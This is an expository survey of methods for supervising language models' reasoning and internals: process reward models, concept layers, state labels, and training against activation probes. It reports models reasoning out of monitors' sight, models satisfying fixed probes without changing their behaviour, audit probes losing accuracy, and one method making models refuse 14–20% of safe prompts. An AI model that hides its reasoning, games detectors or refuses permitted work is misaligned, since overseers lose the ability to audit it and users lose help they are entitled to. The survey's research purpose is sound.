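Z is the written thought, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict, and R what the network has computed before it starts to write. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict given R. The second increases with the judge's error rate P_e until that rate reaches 50%. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the step labels were also known. If the three terms are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits, the thought carries at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

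That is a weak guarantee. The bound can never exceed one bit because the verdict is yes or no, whereas identifying the first wrong step out of ten, or saying that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The evidence that the judge can locate mistakes comes from the experiments. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct's 79.4. A related model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before giving the labels, but only 0.7 when it gave the labels directly.

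Each term of the bound corresponds to a way the method can fail. If the network can guess the verdict from superficial features, it can skip checking the steps. If training does not make the verdicts more accurate, there is no improvement to transfer to the step judgements. If the steps do not determine the outcome, the network can give a good verdict without judging the steps well. This last problem affects agents, which can fail by leaving something out without taking any clearly wrong step. The same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

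The x-ray solution would cause trouble for the same reason. If the outcome label records only that the final answer, 18, is correct, a judge that notices the mistake in step 2 and rejects the solution gets no reward.

Fan and colleagues identify a fourth condition, a weak starting model. One older model quickly got better at verdicts, while its step judgements improved briefly and then got worse. It appeared to have learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

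Better judgement of steps improved the final answers only slightly. When the 4-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to each problem, average accuracy was 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. The benefit was mainly in the steps, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiments.

### What the written steps leave out

Process supervision grades only the reasoning a model writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may take place in its activations, and that this matters most when the model might deceive.

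The concern has grown as models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that the most advanced models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked to hide something, have more control over what their reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which happens before any reasoning steps are graded.

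A model that can work out the answer, 18, internally could then write four correct steps. A process reward model would rate all four as correct, even though they didn't help produce the answer. Developers would need labels on the hidden states to supervise the computation that produced it.

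## Concept layers and state labels inside transformers

Labels on hidden states can name the topics of a text or give the exact intermediate results of a calculation. Guide Labs used topic labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Like nearly all current language models, Steerling-8B is a *transformer*, a network whose layers update each token's hidden state using the hidden states of other tokens. It learned by filling in randomly masked tokens.

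### Splitting the hidden state

In an ordinary transformer, the output layer turns the final hidden state h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for labelled concept i, and Kᵢ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. uⱼ and Uⱼ are the corresponding score and vector for unlabelled concept j, which the model forms on its own. There are 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones, and ε is the residual.

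Because the output layer is linear, each concept adds a separate amount, which can be calculated exactly, to each token's score. If the concept "court cases" has a score of 0.9 and the dot product of its vector with the output weights for "judge" is 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for "judge".

The three parts always add up to h, so the output layer can receive everything it would receive in an ordinary model. The residual is a side channel, like those in some concept bottleneck models. Training randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

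### Labelling a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts covered the training text, so Madsen and colleagues built one with an automated system called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.
2. Have the language model Mistral Small tag each chunk with its topics, purpose and style, which produces about 14 million different tags.
3. Group similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discard the incoherent ones, have Mistral Small name the rest, and merge near-duplicates.
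4. Train a smaller model on 2.3 million labelled chunks, then use it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

Mistral Small also graded the smaller model's labels on held-out text, giving them an average of 2.94 on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. In a separate test, people read a list of words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it. They gave Atlas's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. These ratings support the names, but they don't test whether the labels on individual chunks are right.

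### What the losses reward

A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, not which tokens express it. Training therefore combines the concept's scores k₁, k₂, … at the chunk's masked tokens into one probability,

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

and compares P with the label. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.84, so one high score is enough. But a score of 0.02 on each of 100 tokens gives 0.87, so the model can also satisfy the loss without locating the concept at all. The loss also treats every unreported concept as absent.

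The full objective adds three losses, each with a weight of 1, to the ordinary loss for predicting tokens:

L = L_tokens + L_concepts + L_reconstruction + L_independence

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts the annotator found. The independence loss penalizes covariance between the labelled and unlabelled parts, so that they carry different information.

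Early in training, the model's own concept scores are poor, so the output layer receives the annotator's labels instead. Madsen and colleagues gradually reduced this substitution to half the time. When they reduced it to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter test model, the concept vectors matched their names less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. They kept some substitution until a later training stage, then removed it because no labels are available when the finished model runs.

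Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence of how well it detects concepts. The annotator reported about eight concepts per chunk on held-out text, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports a more informative measure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting labelled concepts in held-out text.

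### How much passes through the labelled concepts

To measure how far predictions depend on concepts, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute contributions of the three parts to a token's score and calculate

(labelled + unlabelled) / (labelled + unlabelled + residual).

The reported average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, with no separate figure for the labelled concepts. Contributions of 1, 6 and 1 would give 0.875, as would 6, 1 and 1.

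The unlabelled share is probably large, because the reconstruction loss trains that part to supply everything the labels leave out. In the smaller test model, giving the unlabelled part more parameters raised the combined figure from about 0.80 to 0.90.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when trained without a residual, the test model levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 36% when trained with one.

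That result seems to conflict with an earlier one from the same company. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) report that a version with no residual almost matched the accuracy of ordinary models with the same backbone. Compression may explain the difference. To save parameters, the later design restricts the unlabelled part to 256 independent directions, too few to reproduce everything in h.

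### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Scores are averaged over seven benchmarks for the base models, and over a different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
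| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base model scores about 6 points below the average of its comparison models, and the instruction-trained model about 12 points below. All of the comparison models are old by the standards of late 2026. They were also trained on different data, and their scores come mostly from their developers' reports, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts lower performance.

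Pairs of smaller models with the same backbone and data, one with concepts and one without, allow a better comparison. Madsen and colleagues conclude from these pairs that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. But the largest of these models used about a 250th of Steerling-8B's compute, and the team reports no version of Steerling-8B without concepts. The smallest pairs are also hard to interpret, because the concept layer accounts for nearly 90% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

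### Separation and scale

In the smaller models, the covariance between the labelled and unlabelled parts fell as compute increased. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that larger models separate their concepts better. Ismail and colleagues had also found better separation in larger models, although the accuracy of concept detection stayed flat.

Steerling-8B fits this trend only loosely. Its independence loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone but worse than the 0.62 forecast from its parameters and training tokens. The loss stayed low for most of the first stage of training, rose to about 2.7 near the end, fell to 1.55 after further training with a revised loss function, and rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

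Covariance is also an imperfect measure of separation because it detects only linear relationships and depends on the length of the vectors. If a model halves the length of both parts, the loss falls sixteenfold even though they overlap as much as before.

### Changing outputs through concepts

Because each concept has its own vector, developers can try to change what the model writes by adding that vector to its hidden states. This worked poorly after the first stage of training. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues added the vectors.

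They then trained the model on text with concept labels on individual tokens, adding each concept's vector at the tokens that express it. One loss rewarded a high score for that concept, and another rewarded assigning probability to any of the words typical of it. A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2, and the combined grade for expressing the concept and for fluency rose from 1.020 to 1.148. Before this training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156.

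Some training objectives reward a model only for predicting any of a set of related words. These objectives supervise outputs, although researchers call them concept-level. Suppose a text continues with "doctor", and the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.2 and "physician" 0.3. The ordinary loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, while a loss that counts either word as right is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The second loss counts more words as right, but it is still outcome supervision because it places no requirement on how the hidden layers represent doctors.

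To suppress a concept, Steerling-8B subtracts the concept's vector from the hidden states, then directly lowers the scores of tokens that match the vector. If the model writes less about explosives after that concept is suppressed, it might have stopped drawing on the concept, or it might only have become less likely to use certain words.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests whether intervening on a model's concepts reduces harmful responses to prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The share of prompts that produced a harmful response fell from 80% to 29%, which Guide Labs says is better than an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model achieved after training on 10,000 corrective examples. The intervention combined suppression with copying the concept scores of a refusal, "I cannot help with that", onto the model's response, so the result does not show what suppression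 achieves alone. Guide Labs also does not report how often the intervention makes the model refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model could score 0% by refusing everything.

Guide Labs itself ran all of these tests of Steerling-8B, including concept detection, separation and steering. An outside commentator, in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, worries that the concept loss could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts driving its decisions. The exact contributions partly address this concern, because a concept's vector is used to calculate each token's score, but they do not rule out leakage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender.

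### Supervising the exact state of a program

Intermediate labels for a computer program are unambiguous because a simulator can calculate the program's state after every step. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) use this to train small transformers, most with about 11 million parameters, on two puzzles. In Folding, the model reads a list of paper folds and predicts which parts of the original sheet a punch would go through. In GridShift, it tracks labels as rows and columns of a grid shift. Training programs have one to four steps, and the longer test programs have five to eight.

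The training objective is

L = L_answer + λ · average over steps t of [1 − cos(g(hₜ), zₜ)],

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, zₜ encodes the program's true state, and g is a small network that predicts zₜ from hₜ. The cosine is 1 when prediction and target point in the same direction. This is the general form, and in practice several prediction heads share the work, each with its own loss.

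Gokul and Meher also varied how the transformer encodes each token's position. *Absolute* encoding marks the token's place in the sequence, and longer programs include positions that never appeared in training. *Rotary* encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The table counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. The first two columns of results average three training runs. The last two come from a single run and use a larger sheet or grid as well as longer programs.

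| Positions | State labels | Folding, longer | GridShift, longer | Folding, longer and larger | GridShift, longer and larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | 2.1% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Absolute | None, 50% more training steps | – | – | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Absolute | Shuffled between examples | – | – | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Absolute | Correct | 2.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Rotary | None | 65.1% | 57.5% | 1.8% | 22.4% |
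| Rotary | Correct | 66.7% | 59.8% | 2.2% | 22.5% |

Nearly all the improvement in *ORION* comes from rotary position encoding. The abstract credits state supervision with reaching 66.7% on longer programs, but rotary encoding reaches 65.1% without state labels. Correct labels add 1.6 points on Folding and 2.3 on GridShift.

The controls all use absolute positions, so they cannot show whether even this small gain depends on correct labels. Among models with absolute positions, correct labels did no better than shuffled ones or extra training. Testing whether the gain depends on correct labels would require a model with rotary positions and shuffled labels. The extra-training control also favors ORION, because it allows for a 50% increase in training time, while computing and using the state labels increased it by 181%.

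### One label per program

Gokul and Meher varied the share of steps with labels in another single-run experiment on Folding. Accuracy outside the training range was 9.9% with every step labelled, 10.1% with one labelled step per program, and 9.5% with no state labels. A single run cannot distinguish such small differences, so the experiment gives little reason to think that either amount of labelling helped.

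One label could plausibly be enough because a correct first state determines the layer counts that follow. After a fold, the number of layers at any point equals the number that stayed there plus the number that landed on top, and one of ORION's losses requires the predicted states to obey this rule. Testing the idea would require a setting where full labelling clearly beats no labelling.

State labels may help more in wider models. In a model with 26 million parameters and rotary positions, they raised accuracy on longer Folding programs from 54.6% to 62.8%, and the labelled model scored higher in all five training runs. The gain was 0.4 points at 11 million parameters and zero at 3.5 million. Pretraining with state labels on one puzzle also helped models adapt to the other in every run, by 8.5 points from Folding to GridShift and 3.5 points in the reverse direction. These are the best results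 for ORION, though neither experiment includes a control with shuffled labels.

Other measurements suggest that the labels changed the hidden states more than the answers. With labels, the hidden state moved in smaller, more regular steps as a program ran. This happened even with absolute positions, where accuracy on longer programs stayed near zero. Gokul and Meher also used a probe to find the directions that carried the program's state and removed them from the final layer. Accuracy did not change, so the model may not have been using the information in that layer.

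### Supervising latent reasoning steps

Language models can also reason in *latent* steps, feeding a hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing words. This saves tokens, but training on the final answer alone doesn't constrain what each step represents. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that adding more latent steps with only this supervision can make training collapse, because the hidden states become too similar to carry distinct information.

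Its remedy is to train a second network, a decoder, to write out the matching reasoning step from each latent state. If zₖ is the k-th latent state and sₖ is the written step it should represent, the added loss is

−Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ).

Training also uses errors in the decoder's text to adjust the model that produced zₖ. For the x-ray problem, the first latent state would have to contain enough information for the decoder to write "12 × 5 = 60". Developers discard the decoder after training, so the finished model runs as fast as before. On the small model GPT-2, the method improved accuracy by 8.2 points over Coconut, an earlier latent-reasoning method. On an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it improved accuracy by 3.0 points over another method, CODI.

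These gains are larger than most of ORION's, perhaps because answer-only training was failing in a way that step labels could fix. The labels also take less work to produce where written solutions already exist, since nobody has to define the exact state of a program. As with a probe, though, decoding a step from a latent state does not show that the model uses that step.

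## Probes on activations as a training signal

The state labels in *ORION* describe a calculation that a model should carry out. Developers can also label a model's behavior, for example whether a response is harmful or dishonest, fit a probe to those labels, and train the model to lower the probe's score. This is appealing because the text of a response often does not reveal whether the model is lying, but the activations might.

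The basic loop has three steps:

1. Fit a probe on completions (responses to prompts) that already have labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless".
2. Let the model write new completions and apply the probe to the activations behind them.
3. Update the model to lower the score for the unwanted property, then return to step 2, with or without refitting the probe.

Radiologists had labeled every x-ray that Koh and colleagues' probe-style model learned from, but nobody labels the new completions when a probe's score is the training signal. Training lowers that score, which is an improvement only as long as the score tracks the conduct the probe is meant to detect.

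### Three uses of the score

One option is to add the score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, minimize

L_text + λ · p(h),

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h stands for the activations in one layer, and p(h) is the probe's probability that they belong to a toxic response. Training works back through the probe to adjust the model's weights.

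A developer can instead use the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which does not require backpropagating through the probe. The probe can also run on a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. The reward then depends only on the text, not on the activations of the model being trained, so the probe is closer to an unusual grader for outcome supervision than to internal supervision.

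The score can also rank completions for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

The probe is used only to label one response in each pair as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). Here p is the current model's probability for a response, p₀ is the original model's, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, each pair starts with a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one.

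### Reducing toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz tried the loss and the ranking on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. For the ranking, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and the replies with the lowest and highest probe scores for each comment were paired. In a comparison run, a text classifier chose the pairs. The table shows the share of toxic replies to 100 new comments, and how well two kinds of probe could detect toxicity after training. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

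| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Ranking by probe removed more than a third of the toxic replies, and ranking by classifier removed about half. The comparison favours the classifier because it also supplied the probes' labels and measured the final toxicity. Three or four replies in 100 are too few to tell which method is better, and Wehner and Fritz ran each method only once. They had not expected probes to do better on toxicity, which is visible in the text.

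More surprisingly, the AUC columns show that training on the classifier's choices, which depend only on text, made toxicity harder to detect in the activations than training on the probes' choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to learn a probe's preferences, a model has to keep the distinction that the probe relies on.

Adding the probe's score to the loss helped little. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while training with the probe penalty raised it to 35%.

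### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests a probe loss much more fully. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B without safeguards. They also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to be more honest.

Their simplest probe computes z = w·h + b for each token, with positive values indicating the unwanted property. The loss for a token is a *hinge loss*,

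max(0, 1 + z).

A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the loss, a token with z = −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The loss therefore provides no gradient for a token once it is on the right side of the boundary by a margin of 1. It also does not specify what a good response would contain.

A second loss limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour on ordinary requests:

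β · Σ p_base · log(p_base / p), summed over possible next tokens,

where p_base is the original model's probability for a token and p the current model's. Suppose the original model gave two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives each 0.5. The sum is 0.19, and with β = 16, the setting for Mistral, the penalty is 3.1. With β = 4, the setting for Llama, it is 0.77.

The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions, then updated each model 50 times, using 16 prompts per update. They kept the probe fixed in one version and, in another, trained it further after every update, using the current model's activations on the same 1,500 completions. Refitting needs no new labels, but it requires running all the completions through the model again each time.

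StrongREJECT was used to score responses to 100 prompts from 0 to 1 for how far they gave usable help with a harmful request. With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Models can therefore learn to satisfy a detector without changing their behaviour. Refitted probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as continuing from the old one, so keeping the probe current was what mattered.

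Some versions replaced the single probe with 16 and required each token to satisfy all of them. A set of 16 non-linear probes reduced harmfulness more than one linear probe did, with a similar loss of general ability. At the start of training, the set was no better than the single probe at telling harmful from harmless activations, so a probe's initial accuracy is a poor predictor of its value in training.

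### More honest answers

The researchers tested honesty with the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure to say something else. The second answer is dishonest if it contradicts the belief the model stated in the first. One prompt demands a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen3-14B invented suppressed records and whistleblowers, while the trained model replied that the evidence for the animal is overwhelming.

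In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the honesty score on 100 such prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with refitted single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of 16 linear ones. General ability did not fall. The labelled examples and training prompts came from a different dataset, in which the model is told to deceive, so the improvement carried over to a new form of pressure. This is the paper's most encouraging result on generalization.

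The exact scores are probably a little high, because the researchers chose which checkpoint of each model to analyse by its honesty on MASK. With 100 prompts, the gap between 0.63 and 0.70 could also be due to chance. MASK checks only one belief per prompt, not the rest of the answer. For example, a trained model's defence of *T. rex* included an apparently invented story that the dinosaur's first skeleton was initially mislabelled as *Diplodocus*.

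### Probes compared with training on outputs

The same researchers compared probe training with DPO on Mistral, giving both methods the same pairs of harmful and harmless completions. Probe training gave a better balance of safety and general ability with few pairs, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs. Mistral was also less harmful after training with refitted probes than after DPO under two standard attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests. On Llama, DPO did best against one attack, but probe training did much better than DPO against the other.

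Both methods in this comparison used the same labelled data, but DPO learned from completions already in the dataset, whereas probe training scored new completions from the model being trained. A text classifier could also score new completions, which might remove some of the probe's advantage. Wehner and Fritz made this closer comparison, using both a probe and a classifier to rank the model's own replies, and found no advantage for the probe.

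Probe training made the models safe, but at the checkpoints the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained only placeholders. A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as a repeated phrase or numbers counting upwards.

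A broken response gets a low harmfulness score, so the scores overstate how well the models handled these requests. A clear refusal would be more useful than a broken response to a user who asks a dangerous but innocent-sounding question. The responses probably break because the loss rewards leaving the harmful region, regardless of where the model ends up. In the honesty experiments, responses stayed coherent and on topic.

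One advantage of the lack of refusals was that a standard method for stripping out refusals changed harmfulness by only −0.03 to 0.07 in models trained with refitted probes. The same method raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

### Rewards read from an unchanged model

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, uses probe scores as rewards to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking a model's claims normally takes a strong model with web search, which is too expensive to run on every completion in reinforcement learning. For *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues ran these checks once, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained probes on the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to predict the results.

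The method uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

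Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes. The table shows each contribution separately.

| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original model, with probes flagging claims and corrections inserted in the text | 31% |
| Trained model, no probes | 10% |
| Trained model, with probes but corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
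| Trained model, with probes, corrections inserted and the best of 32 chosen | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 35 come from the model making fewer false claims after a correction is inserted into its response. Another 13 come from the corrections themselves, and only 10 come from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. The reward did not directly target that last improvement, since it graded only corrections and never the original claims. The trained model made about as many claims per response as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not simply become less informative.

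Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, while computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818, or one ninetieth as much. The probe figure excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both the probes and the evaluation.

With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes found only 56% of all hallucinations. The activations still held information that the model could not easily express in its output. When Prasad and colleagues drew 256 possible corrections for each false claim from the original model, using the probes to choose among them worked nearly 15 percentage points better than asking the model to grade them.

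Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, says the frozen copy is meant to keep the model from learning to defeat the probes. After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment cannot quite show that, because a change in the trained model's activations could affect the reward only by changing the text.

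*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) compares this kind of reward with a probe loss, this time for reducing harmfulness. Unlike the loss, the reward preserved the original probe's accuracy, but it also made models overcautious. They refused 14–20% of safe prompts, compared with 2–10% after training with the loss.

### A better score without better results

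A score that is easy to raise may still be useless as a reward, as a small robot experiment illustrates. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, and finds units whose activity varies with the task and seems to correlate with success. A program then chooses the sequence of movements that scores highest on those units from several candidates.

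The scores rose well above those of randomly chosen movements, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Because there were so few episodes and nothing was trained, the result is a reason for caution in choosing rewards, but it does not measure the effect of training on them.

A unit can indicate success without helping to cause it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) finds a similar gap in language models. Probes could detect the right answer almost perfectly in models of six sizes at eight stages of training, but in 43 of the 48 cases, pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answers no more than pushing them in random directions.

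### Training on the signals used for auditing

Developers who train a model on a probe's score may no longer be able to use that probe as an independent check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that they should therefore never do it, and called it "the most forbidden technique". He distinguished between a model's output, the method the model uses to produce it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He argued that developers should train only on the output, because people rely on the technique to find out that a model is misbehaving.

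Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this rule and agrees with it for language models, but proposes an exception based on the human brain. People feel rewarded when they believe a friend is happy, so something in the brain must respond to beliefs. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what people want but does not directly change what they believe, so a detector attached to beliefs could influence the reward without being directly undermined by it. Language models have no such division, and Byrnes accepts that even a brain-like system could undermine the detector indirectly.

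Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the taboo is premature. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether an internal proxy does more harm is an empirical question. Internals might also contain information that outputs cannot provide, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. Nobody has yet shown that interpretability is reliable enough for auditing, so Nanda does not think researchers should give up a promising training method to protect that use.

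Critics who replied to the post say this overlooks how internals differ from behaviour as a training target. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing further to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone proves that it damages auditing, and argues that companies should instead have to prove that it doesn't. Some of the criticism is less about the research than about the possibility that Goodfire will sell such methods to leading AI companies.

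One commenter is less worried about training on probes because an ordinary reward model is often a linear layer on a language model's final activations, which makes it almost a probe, and developers have used reward models without any obvious damage to interpretability. The comparison fits Goodfire's frozen copy, which is also separate from the model being trained, but it applies much less well to a loss that acts on the trained model's own activations.

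Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simple versions of probe training make the probe ineffective, and that using interpretability for both training and testing creates a tension. Its main suggestion is that developers train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keep slower, more flexible ones for testing, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together, and that any such solution would need extensive testing before use in a leading company's training run. It also recommends methods that avoid "fighting" the training process, which also applies to removing a concept during fine-tuning.

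### Is refitting the riskier choice?

Nanda guessed that after training against a fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new probe that works. Researchers have since been able to test this prediction. Refitting the probe throughout training would make the method more effective, but would be more likely to produce a model whose properties no probe can detect.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests both parts of the guess by fitting a new linear probe to each finished model. The table shows each probe's AUC for detecting harmfulness at the best layer.

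| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Refitted | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Replaced after every update | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Nanda was right that new probes still work after a model is trained against fixed ones, and that refitting the probes makes the method more effective. The predicted drawback of refitting was barely visible, and the only sign of it was that some later layers became harder to read when the probe was replaced after every update. For honesty, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 after training with refitted probes, compared with 0.99 before.

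In the discussion below Nanda's post, a commenter questioned the reasoning behind the guess. The commenter argued that if a model's representations have shifted once and a new probe still works, that does not make it more likely that the next shift will defeat every probe. A reply defending the guess said that repeated refitting will *eventually* make probing impossible because it applies far more pressure. The September results are so far consistent with the commenter's argument, but they cover only fifty updates and cannot rule out a failure after thousands of updates on a larger model.

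*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* suggests that, for auditing, whether the probe is fixed or refitted matters less than whether training backpropagates through it. When it did, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the training probe was refitted. A new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it tended to rate safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones, while new probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

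This complicates a simple division between training and testing tools. The original probes lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onwards, even though the training loss was applied at layer 19, so an auditor could not avoid the problem by reserving a probe on another affected layer. Held-out probes fared better in Wehner and Fritz's experiments, but the training there was gentler. The largest drop in their results followed training on a text classifier's choices, which is evidence against the idea that training on outputs is always safe for auditing.

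A new probe is only as useful as its labels. In the September study, the main test of the new honesty probes used the same kind of instructed deception as their training examples. On MASK, where the pressure to lie takes other forms, a probe fitted on those examples had an AUC of only 0.73 for the original model, and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. The harmfulness probes were also fitted on completions from a public dataset, not on text the trained model wrote. Harmful text is easy to find for labelling, but an auditor who suspects a model of hiding its aims may have no confirmed examples from that model, and so no way to refit the probe to detect that behaviour.

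## Keeping a model from using an unwanted concept

Developers can remove a concept from a model's activations while it learns a task, instead of penalizing a probe's score. The model then has to learn the task without that concept. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as *concept ablation fine-tuning*. Ablation means removal, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset.

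The method is meant for fine-tuning that teaches a model more than the developer wants. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the models also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as recommending self-harm. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trace it to the dataset, where every example combines insecure code with the manner of someone concealing malicious intent, so training cannot separate the two. Labelling the examples for malicious intent would not help, because they would all get the same label.

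### Removing a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning has four steps:

1. Collect activations on the training data, or on an ordinarily fine-tuned model's replies to general chat prompts.
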